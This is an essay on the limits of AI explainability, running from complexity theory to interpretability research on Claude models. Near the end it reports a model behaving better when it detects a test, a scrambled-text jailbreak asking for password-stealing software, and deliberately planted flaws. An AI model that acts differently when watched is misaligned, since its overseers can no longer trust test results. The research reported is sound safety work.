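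Trained networks are machines, yet they fit the brothers' description of an expert fairly well. They learn from a great many cases, respond to the whole position, and come with no list of rules. Stockfish became stronger when its developers made it less "machine-like" in this sense. The term describes how people programmed computers for several decades, so it is useful for distinguishing Deep Blue's evaluation from a grandmaster's judgement, but not machines in general from people.

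Explicit parts do not guarantee that an investigator can understand a machine, either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and treated three video games as its behaviour. Unlike a neuroscientist, they could record every part perfectly and already knew how the chip worked.

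Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study people or animals with brain damage. Some transistors turned out to be essential to only one game. These carried out simple operations such as addition, which that game happened to need in a way the others did not, but a researcher might mistake them for transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors that responded to the brightness of a point on the screen, and for rhythms in the activity of whole regions. These methods produced plenty of patterns, some of which looked like results from real brains, but did not reveal how the chip processed information.

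The experiment shows that an investigator can fail to understand a system that has a complete and fairly simple explanation. This weakens any argument that the failures of neuroscience show that brains have no such explanation. The experiment also suggests that the transistor was the wrong unit to study. Engineers explain the chip by its adders, its registers (small stores for numbers) and the circuits that control them, and mention single transistors mainly to explain how one of these works. However, methods that fail on a microprocessor may do better on a brain, and whether a video game starts up is a crude measure of behaviour.

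### When part-by-part description works

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, offered a way to tell which units to use. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Each part then behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a longer time depends on them only through a few overall quantities.

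His example was the heat in a building with two rooms, separated by a thick wall, and two cubicles in each room. Suppose each cubicle exchanges heat with the other cubicle in its room at a rate of 1 per hour, and with the one on the other side of the wall at a rate of 0.01. The temperature difference between cubicles in the same room then shrinks roughly as e^(−2t), where t is the time in hours, and the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks as e^(−0.02t). After three hours, less than 1% of the difference within each room is left, but 94% of the difference between the rooms remains. From then on, the only information needed from one room to predict the temperature of the other is its average temperature.

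Airliner engineers work in the same way when they tell one another the size and output of a pump but not its inner workings. If the wall were as thin as the partitions, no such summary would be enough, and people would have to track every cubicle at once. People can therefore describe a system part by part if they divide it where the interactions are weak. Jonas and Kording's chip can be described this way, but only by someone who divides it into adders and registers.

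Simon also thought that nearly decomposable systems were more likely to evolve. He imagined a watchmaker whose unfinished work falls apart whenever the telephone rings. If each watch has 1,000 parts and there is a 1% chance of a call at each step, he will finish about four watches in 100,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). A rival who first makes stable pieces of ten parts each will complete about 90% of them (0.99¹⁰), and can then put the pieces together in the same way. If evolution had to build brains from stable pieces, brains should have parts that scientists can study more or less separately. This is likely but not proven, since evolution may have closely connected the pieces once it had them.

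Training adjusts all of a neural network's weights together, so engineers do not assemble its abilities piece by piece. Training does not directly favour weak connections between parts unless engineers add a penalty for tangled ones. Simon suspected that complex systems without separable parts might largely escape human understanding. Researchers have to look for separable parts in a trained network to find out whether it is such a system.

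## Can a model be accurate, complete and comprehensible at once?

A simple count shows that most possible systems have no separable parts or patterns to find. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions can be filled in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. A rule that assigns a yes-or-no verdict to each of them can be written out in full as a list of verdicts. At one bit per verdict and 24,000 bits (3,000 characters) per page, the list takes up about 44 pages.

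Some rules have much shorter descriptions, such as "yes if the applicant ticked yes at least 11 times". Most do not, because there are far fewer short descriptions than rules. Rao (2025) notes in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, because only that many strings of 0s and 1s are that short. So fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description even 11 bits (less than two characters) shorter than the full list. If the form has 30 questions, the list grows to about 45,000 pages.

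Allowing mistakes shortens a description less than one might expect. If a description may get 5% of the N verdicts wrong, there are about 2^(0.286N) ways to choose the wrong ones, so a single description can serve for about that many rules. (The 0.286 comes from the formula −e·log₂e − (1−e)·log₂(1−e), where e is the share of mistakes.) But the descriptions must still cover all 2^N rules, so most rules need at least 71% of the original length, or 31 pages instead of 44.

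### Why real tasks are easier

Nobody could learn such a rule from examples, though. Its verdicts are unrelated, so a network trained on half the list would do no better than guessing on the other half. Any task that a network learns well enough to handle new cases must therefore have some pattern.

A black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 dots has 400 yes-or-no inputs, so there are about 10¹²⁰ possible pictures, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer could store a rule that assigned each picture to a category at random, because the rule would have to list every picture's category. A network that sorts such pictures with a million weights is already a far shorter description than that list.

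Two kinds of regularity help most. The first is that similar cases usually get similar answers. If a credit score changes only gradually with each input, someone can divide each input's range into ten steps and list one score for each combination. That takes 1,000 entries for three inputs but 10²⁰ for twenty. The second is that real cases occupy only a small part of the space of possible ones. In Rao's example, nearly all of the data's 1,000 inputs follow from ten underlying quantities, so the length of the description depends on the ten rather than the 1,000. If twenty facts about a borrower mostly follow from her income, age and debts, a few thousand entries may be enough.

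The counting argument shows that not every system has a short description, but it does not establish whether a face recogniser or a lending model has one.

### What the impossibility proofs leave open

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes two stronger claims about a superintelligent AI that acts in new and unrestricted situations. "Unexplainability" means that for certain decisions, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. "Incomprehensibility" means that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. He accepts that simple systems, such as a tic-tac-toe program, are both explainable and comprehensible.

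His example is a network that decides on mortgages from 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that included all 100 facts and all the weights would be useless, but one that mentioned only the top two would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

A simple explanation of a complex model is sometimes inaccurate, but not always. Suppose a network approves anyone who scores at least 50, and an applicant's two missed payments keep her score below 40 whatever her other 98 answers are. "You were refused because you missed two payments" explains the refusal accurately, and anyone can understand it. It leaves out her exact score, which she may not need.

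Yampolskiy also relies on a counting argument. He represents each decision as a whole number and points out that no method can shorten every number without losing information. This shows that some possible decisions have no short explanation, but not that an AI system will ever make one of them. He replies that a system limited to explainable decisions would not always make the best ones. He may well be right, but he does not estimate how much worse its decisions would be.

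His argument from human limits is more persuasive. Adults give a five-year-old a simplified answer about where babies come from, and he expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be larger. But one of his examples shows how people can cope with the gap. A chess program could justify a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A player can check the moves without knowing how the program found them, just as a surgeon's colleagues can check her reasons without knowing what she was thinking.

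Yampolskiy concludes that "a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable". This claim goes well beyond his definitions, which concern only certain decisions and require complete accuracy.

Rao gives a more precise result. Rao treats an AI system as a function f that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as another function, g, that approximates f. The complexity of a function, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input. This is because, if they always gave the same output, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

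An error on one input may not matter. Suppose a bank's system follows three short rules, except that it approves anyone who enters a particular 1,000-digit code. The three rules are much simpler than the system and, as the theorem requires, they are wrong about at least one input. If the code got there by accident, no customer will ever type it, but if a dishonest programmer put it there, it may be the most important fact about the system. The theorem holds in both cases and does not identify which inputs the explanation gets wrong or how many there are.

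Rao also states, incorrectly, that every noticeably simpler explanation of a random rule is wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. An explanation that lists nine-tenths of the verdicts correctly and puts "yes" for the rest is noticeably simpler, but it will be wrong about only roughly 5% of all inputs.

Another weakness is that K measures length, which is a poor guide to comprehensibility. Anyone can use a telephone directory despite its length, while a one-line loop that halves even numbers, and triples odd ones and adds one, has baffled mathematicians for decades.

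Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. But the theorem shows only that the error is greater than zero, and someone would have to measure it in each case to know whether it is negligible. The theorem does support Rao's more modest advice that regulators who demand explanations should state how much error they will accept.

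### Predictors that have to be complex

Wyeth used a theorem by Shane Legg to argue that powerful predictors cannot stay simple. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg counts a sequence as learned if the program eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes, and allows the program unlimited data, memory and computing time. Even then, a program that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. The simplest such programs are only slightly more complex than that.

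The word "every" is essential, because a very simple program can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever. All the complexity of such a sequence is in the random digits, which the program can get wrong and still count as having learned the sequence.

Legg also proved that a single short program can learn every sequence whose nth digit can be computed within 2ⁿ steps. For the 300th digit, that limit is about 10⁹⁰ steps. Sequences that force a predictor to be complex must therefore take so many steps that no real computer could go on producing them for long. If the theorem about complex predictors is meant to show that AI systems must be complex because the world is, it relies on sequences that the world is unlikely to contain.

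However, Legg's short program would be far too slow to use in practice. Before each prediction, it rereads all the data and runs every possible program up to a certain length, looking for one whose output matches the data so far. The program stays short because the facts it has learned are in the data, not in its code. A practical system cannot start from scratch for each prediction, so it has to store what it has learned in some usable form. The theorem does not establish how long that form must be or whether people could read it.

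### A hundred lines of code and millions of weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) ask how far anyone could compress a trained network. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it recognises a cat except by pointing to those weights.

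Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go. People have long tried to distil the game into books, largely without success, because however many rules a student learns, the ones she hasn't learned would still improve her play considerably.

Like 1a3orn, Lillicrap and Kording blame the complexity of the world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, and people know many such facts about each of roughly 30,000 kinds of object. A short description of that knowledge would have to leave most of it out.

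The evidence on compression suggests that a network's size is not the only obstacle to understanding it, and perhaps not the main one. AlexNet, a well-known network that classifies photographs, has over 60 million weights, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*. At 32 bits each, they would fill 80,000 pages. Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers had trouble compressing networks for the same collection of photographs, ImageNet, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Those numbers would fill only 133 pages, the length of a short book, but nobody can understand them either.

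The two researchers accept that someone may yet find a language for describing trained networks compactly. Their test for such a language is that programmers could use it to write a strong Go program without training. This test is stricter than comprehensibility requires, since a doctor can use a description of the heart to predict what a drug will do without being able to build a heart.

Physicists can predict a gas's behaviour from its temperature and pressure without following every molecule. Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that similar summary quantities exist for brains, because the molecules in a gas are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. This is a good reason not to expect anything as simple as temperature, but it does not rule out a description with thousands of parts. Researchers can measure how much of a network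 such descriptions cover.

Their own advice is to explain networks, and brains, by how they learn. The 2020 review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* reports a similar proposal, to describe a network by its layout, its training objective and the procedure that adjusts its weights. The review points out that this description leaves out the training data, which are not compact, and asks whether scientists must include the whole ImageNet dataset in their account of vision.

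With the data included, the recipe is complete in the sense that an engineer could use it to rebuild the network. But she could not use it to work out why the network classified a particular dog as a cat.

### Copying a model or replacing it

Rao's theorem is about whether a simpler system can reproduce the outputs of a given complex one, but people who want to predict the world don't need to reproduce an existing model. Suppose a bank's network correctly predicts whether 900 of 1,000 past borrowers repaid. A short list of rules might also be right about 900 but wrong about a different 100, so it would disagree with the network about 200 borrowers. With a fidelity of 80%, the list would be a poor explanation of the network, but it would predict repayment just as accurately and be much easier to understand.

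The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants organisations to use models of this kind for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explaining an opaque model after the fact perpetuates bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and that people should design models that are interpretable from the start. She says they don't generally have to give up accuracy to do so. She told Nautilus that a complex model may have many possible explanations, and asked, "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?"

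A readable model can never fit existing data better than the best-fitting model of any kind, because readable models are among the candidates. But it sometimes predicts new cases better, since a very flexible model may also learn chance patterns in its training data. So experiments are needed to find out whether readability reduces accuracy, and the answer varies.

The best-known experiment concerned pneumonia. According to Nautilus, a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to identify low-risk patients, treat them as outpatients and keep hospital beds for the rest. The team tried neural networks and several other methods, including one that produced readable rules. The networks were the most accurate, but the readable rules revealed an error, since one of them told doctors to send asthmatics home. Rich Caruana and his colleagues thought the networks had certainly learned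 the same pattern, but nobody could have read it in the weights.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues published a second attempt, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. It reports state-of-the-art accuracy from the model that shows a doctor a graph for each factor. This is one clear exception to the usual view, described at the start of the paper, that the most accurate methods are unintelligible and that intelligible ones are often significantly less accurate.

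The asthma error also shows that test scores can make a readable model look worse than it is. Asthmatics in the hospital's records did survive more often. A doctor who deletes the asthma term therefore probably makes the model much safer for future asthmatics but slightly less accurate on those records, so her correction would look like a loss in a table of results.

In other cases people do have to choose. Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, built a neural network for a large insurance company and also offered it a less accurate model made of rules. The company chose the rules, even though it employed people who were good at mathematics and every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. Stockfish's developers instead gave up their readable evaluation for a stronger network.

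Rudin's case seems strongest where each input already means something to people, such as a patient's age or a borrower's debts. A single pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself, so a program has to build features out of thousands of pixels before it can apply useful rules. Rudin told Nautilus that in areas like vision, interpretations are "completely within the eye of the beholder". She is more hopeful in her 2018 paper, which includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models might replace opaque ones. She is right that people do not always have to trade accuracy for readability, but an equally accurate readable model may not exist for every task.

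### When people misread a readable model

A model can be fully transparent and still be too complex to understand. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for comprehensibility but not sufficient. One of their examples is the decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests, with each result determining the next test. A small tree is easy to follow, but a tree with 20 yes-or-no tests in a row can have over a million endings, too many for anyone to take in.

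People also misread trees that are small enough to draw. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people shown a diagram of a tree tended to pick the feature in the first question as the most important one. This can be quite wrong. If a lender's tree first asks whether the applicant is a person or a company, and then in either case refuses anyone who has missed a payment, the first question makes no difference to anyone's result.

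Even a simple formula is hard to understand if its inputs are obscure. A model that adds up five numbers is easy to calculate, but a doctor will not learn much from the sum if each number is a complicated mixture of a patient's test results. Juliano (2019), in *Position Paper*, proposes that learning systems should express their models as ordinary source code, but admits that the first ones would probably be full of meaningless names. A programmer would then not know what any of the code was for, even with access to all of it.

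Comprehensibility also depends on the reader. Engineers may understand a model that makes no sense to the patients it affects. Working memory holds only about seven items, but experience lets people group many details into one familiar unit, so a specialist can follow an explanation that overwhelms a beginner. Sokol and Vogt therefore think that someone who calls a model interpretable should say for whom and in what situation.

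One way to make a large model useful is to show people only the part that concerns them. Any one applicant's path through the tree with a million endings has just 20 questions, so a clerk can explain her result in 20 lines. For a shorter explanation, he can compare two neighbouring endings and tell her that she would have got the loan if her debts had been £2,000 lower. Both explanations are true of the model but incomplete, since neither would help the next applicant.

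This works even for the random rule with 20 inputs. Its full description takes 44 pages, but anyone can look up a single verdict in a moment. The difficulty arises only when someone wants to know about all the verdicts at once.

### Gears and atoms

How complete a description is therefore depends partly on the question being asked. A car's differential illustrates this. When a car goes round a bend, its outer wheels travel further than its inner ones, so the two driven wheels have to turn at different speeds even though one engine drives both. The engine turns a casing between them, and small gears inside the casing link the two half-axles. On a straight road, the small gears do not spin on their own pins, and both wheels turn as fast as the casing. In a bend, the small gears spin, speeding up one wheel by exactly as much as they slow down the other.

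The speeds of the two wheels therefore add up to twice the speed of the casing. If the inner wheel follows a circle with a radius of 4.5 metres and the outer wheel one of 6 metres, their speeds are in the ratio of three to four. When the casing turns 350 times a minute, the inner wheel turns 300 times and the outer one 400. A car with one wheel on ice can get stuck because the same rule allows that wheel to spin at twice the speed of the casing while the other stands still.

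This description omits every atom in the gears. It is still a complete answer to how fast each wheel turns, because as long as the gears hold together, no fact about their atoms would improve the prediction. Someone who asks why a tooth snapped needs a different description, of the metal, the oil and the loads the gear has carried. A list of all the atoms would in principle contain the answers to both questions, but nobody could find them in it.

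Rao defines explanations for a purpose in much the same way. The person who asks for one must specify which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable, what kind of explanation is acceptable and how complex it may be. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her needs an explanation that is accurate for her case and similar ones. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank discriminates against women needs one that covers all applicants, but only the effect of their sex on the result. Each may get a short, accurate answer about a model that neither could understand as a whole.

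People may leave out something that matters to the question without noticing. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University had software design a circuit to tell two audio tones apart. After thousands of rounds of rearranging the components, the software found a layout that worked almost perfectly. It used fewer components than a human engineer would have needed, and several of them were not connected to the rest, yet the circuit stopped working without them. Thompson found that they affected their neighbours through slight electromagnetic interference, which engineers normally try to prevent and wiring diagrams don't show.

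An engineer can test for such omissions by changing whatever the description leaves out. If a mechanic replaces a differential's steel gears with bronze ones that have the same teeth, the wheels turn at the same speeds, so an explanation of those speeds can leave out the metal. When Thompson copied his layout onto another batch of components, or changed the temperature of the room, the circuit failed, so the wiring diagram didn't fully explain how the circuit told the tones apart. Researchers can test an explanation of a neural network in the same way, by altering the parts it ignores and checking whether the network's answers change.

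## How much of a trained neural network can be read today?

Researchers can trace some of the steps behind some of a large network's answers. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Much of the detailed evidence comes from the AI company Anthropic, which studies its own LLMs, the Claude models.

An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then many units called neurons process each token's list separately. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

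Some neurons have a clear function. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a neuron in an image network that detects cars, partly by responding to neurons that detect wheels underneath. But most neurons in an LLM respond to many unrelated words and ideas. The likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. If so, the neuron would be the wrong unit to study, as the single transistor was for the video-game chip.

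Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example. Suppose their activity is (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. Neither neuron means anything by itself, but anyone who knows the three patterns can tell which concept is present. The scheme fails if all three concepts come up at once, because the patterns then add to (0, 0). It works well as long as each piece of text involves only a few of the concepts the model can represent.

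A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find such patterns, which researchers call features. It converts a list of neuron activity, x, into a much longer list with one number per feature, then rebuilds x from that list. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖² + λS, where x̂ is the rebuilt version, S is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the example, a successful autoencoder would turn the two numbers into three, usually with only one above zero. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts in which it is most active and checking which words it makes more likely.

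A transcoder is similar, but it predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input. Researchers can therefore run the model with the transcoder in place of those neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a transcoder trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. It had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

### From Dallas to Austin

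Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might be repeating a similar sentence from its training data, or it might get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the substitute model to find out.

They began with a graph of the features that were active on this prompt. Each arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight that connects that feature to the next. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature's total input, which is the sum of all the arrows that point to it. To make these sums exact, they fixed attention at its values for this prompt and added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the substitute's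 neuron outputs and the real ones.

Such a graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a program keeps only the features and arrows that most influence the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then grouped related features by hand. Their final diagram had a route from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital", and the two met at "say Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model apparently uses a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

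This described only the substitute, and Haiku might have worked differently, so the researchers altered features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also ran the sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the original sentence with these, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

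The swap is good evidence that the answer depends on the Texas step, since a model that had only memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" should not have named California's capital. But the tests are coarse, because the researchers altered whole groups of features at once and pushed them well below zero instead of just switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues also say they typically tried their alterations at several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

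Researchers can study addition in more detail because they can run every problem with two numbers below 100. On 36 + 59, one group of Haiku's features estimates the rough size of the sum, another computes that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and the two results combine to give 95. Haiku describes a different method when asked. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer became 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. If the same pattern held, suppressing the features for the final 9 would have given 92, but it gave 91.

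The researchers also found that they had mislabelled several features. Based on samples of ordinary text, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "6 plus 9". They noticed the mistake only because they could plot the feature's response to all 10,000 problems. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so wrong labels for features related to refusals would be much harder to detect.

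### What the graphs leave out

The substitute is only a moderately faithful copy. The best one for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. Ameisen and colleagues limited these tests to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text. The error nodes make the outputs match exactly on any single prompt, but this match isn't evidence that the substitute reaches its answer in the same way.

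A better test is to alter the same features in both models and compare the effects. These were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs did better at predicting which features depend on which. When the researchers removed one feature and measured the effect on another, the measured effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted.

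These readings are also incomplete. The substitute's average error in reproducing the neurons' output was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They were judging their own method, so outsiders may well put the share lower.

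Simplifying a graph makes it less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on a completeness scale from 0 to 1. Cutting it to 55 nodes, the usual setting, lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Anthropic says it takes a few hours to understand what the method finds, even on prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains a single token, so at one hour per graph, a 300-token answer would take more than seven working weeks, though the graphs for neighbouring tokens would presumably have much in common.

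Some gaps are more serious than these averages suggest. The graphs take attention as given, so they don't explain why the model attends to some parts of the text more than others. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. The graphs also leave out features that are inactive because they have been suppressed. For example, one set of features makes Haiku say that it can't answer, and familiar names normally suppress them. To explain why Haiku sometimes invents an answer, a researcher has to know why those features were inactive.

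The method works worst on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled capitals and misspelt words to ask Haiku for password-stealing software, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. Attackers often use inputs like this one, so the method may be weakest on the inputs people most need to understand. Lindsey and colleagues accept that it could easily miss whatever makes a model dangerous, and that finding nothing would be only weak evidence of safety.

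Other groups can check at least some of this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws these graphs for models whose weights are public. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and elsewhere have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the research.

### Turning activity into sentences

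*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that gives researchers sentences to read instead of graphs. It starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first receives a list of numbers representing the model's internal activity at one token and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the list. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the text has to contain information about the activity.

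The researchers applied the method to Haiku 3.5 and two newer models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They measured success as 1 − E/E₀, where E is the error of the rebuilt lists and E₀ is the error from always guessing the average list. The scores reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the rebuilt lists still missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation. Opus 4.6 had the lowest scores for most of its training, though the researchers had not designed the three runs for comparison.

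This training doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the paragraphs, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The second copy still rebuilt the activity almost as well, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

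They also tested whether the text describes anything that affects the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before the model started the next line, which ended in "rabbit". The 2026 study found the same plan in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activity. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description, converted the original and edited versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. This made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

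The method has already helped Anthropic find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The idea that the user's first language was really Russian kept appearing in the descriptions, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

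However, the descriptions contain false statements at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call "a substantial rate", and further training did not reduce it. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a specific chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Statements about a text's general theme were more often true than statements about details, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Detail in these descriptions is therefore a reason for suspicion, whereas in the card-trick experiment the amount of detail in people's explanations of their choices did not indicate whether they were right.

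The researchers could count these mistakes because they had the original text to compare. They most want to know what a model represents but never writes down, such as whether its activity indicates that it is being tested, and they have no record of that to compare. So they checked whether the descriptions mention a test more often when the model really is being tested. The descriptions did mention tests more often then than in ordinary use, even when the model wrote nothing about being tested. Among 50 ordinary transcripts of people using Claude to write software, only two were flagged, and in both the people were discussing how to design tests. This supports using the method to compare large groups of transcripts, but a single description could still be wrong.

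### Diagnosis or complete understanding?

Amodei wants researchers to develop a scan, like an MRI for AI, that would reliably reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power. He expected this to take five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful systems might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to be able to detect most problems in its models by 2027. As evidence of progress, he described an exercise where one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, though not that the teams needed them. Amodei also conceded that the 30 million features researchers had found in Claude 3 Sonnet were a small fraction of the total, which he thought might be a billion or more.

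The following month, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that the whole approach was probably mistaken. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so they thought it unlikely that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph. They saw no reason for AI researchers to start from single neurons, since meteorologists do not follow single molecules. They also warned that a short explanation leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

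The warning about rare cases is convincing, and the scrambled request for malware illustrates it well. The argument about terabytes is weaker because it does not apply to a graph that covers one question about one sentence. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite Polanyi to suggest that expecting a step-by-step account of an AI system's reasoning would be ambitious, but researchers who swap Texas for California do not rely on the network's own account of its reasoning.

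Hendrycks and Hiscott's best evidence is the field's record. Their essay in AI Frontiers cites saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly most influenced a network's output. In 2020, researchers found that setting some of a network's layers to random values barely changed the maps. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on a decade of work "roughly nonexistent", a judgment that was harsh in 2025 and has become harder to defend since the discovery of the faulty translations. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons at once, an approach Hendrycks has used in his own research.

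Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a less drastic conclusion. Its leader, Neel Nanda, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would instead choose tasks on which it could measure progress towards making AI safer. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

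Nanda's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in certain safety tests, apparently because it behaved better when a situation looked like a test. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%, which gave Anthropic a more realistic idea of how the model might behave in use. The researchers did not need to know how the model detected tests, so the example is a strong case for trying simple methods first.

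*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, objects that researchers who adopt this policy will stop trying to understand models. Tools for examining a network's internals take more work than tools that use only its outputs, but practical tasks score both only on their results. Research that reveals how a model works without improving the score will therefore tend to disappear. The post gives the method that writes descriptions as an example. Nobody can tell which part of the activity led to which sentence, and the network that writes the descriptions may add information that isn't in the activity.

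This is a weakness of the descriptions, but researchers can combine them with slower methods. In one test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic rigged a calculating tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on its own result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then drew a graph, which showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was processing the question. If researchers abandoned such graphs because faster tools score better on practical tasks, they would lose one of their few ways to check those tools' results.

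## Can AI systems explain themselves better than people can?

Language models explain their answers as readily as people do, and their explanations can be just as wrong. But researchers can sometimes check a model's explanation against what the model did, as they have with how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, the other uses the final 6 and 9 to determine that it ends in 5, and Haiku combines the results to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got this answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how Haiku reached 95 in this conversation and found the same features as when it was given only the sum, so the different wording had not made it switch to the carrying method.

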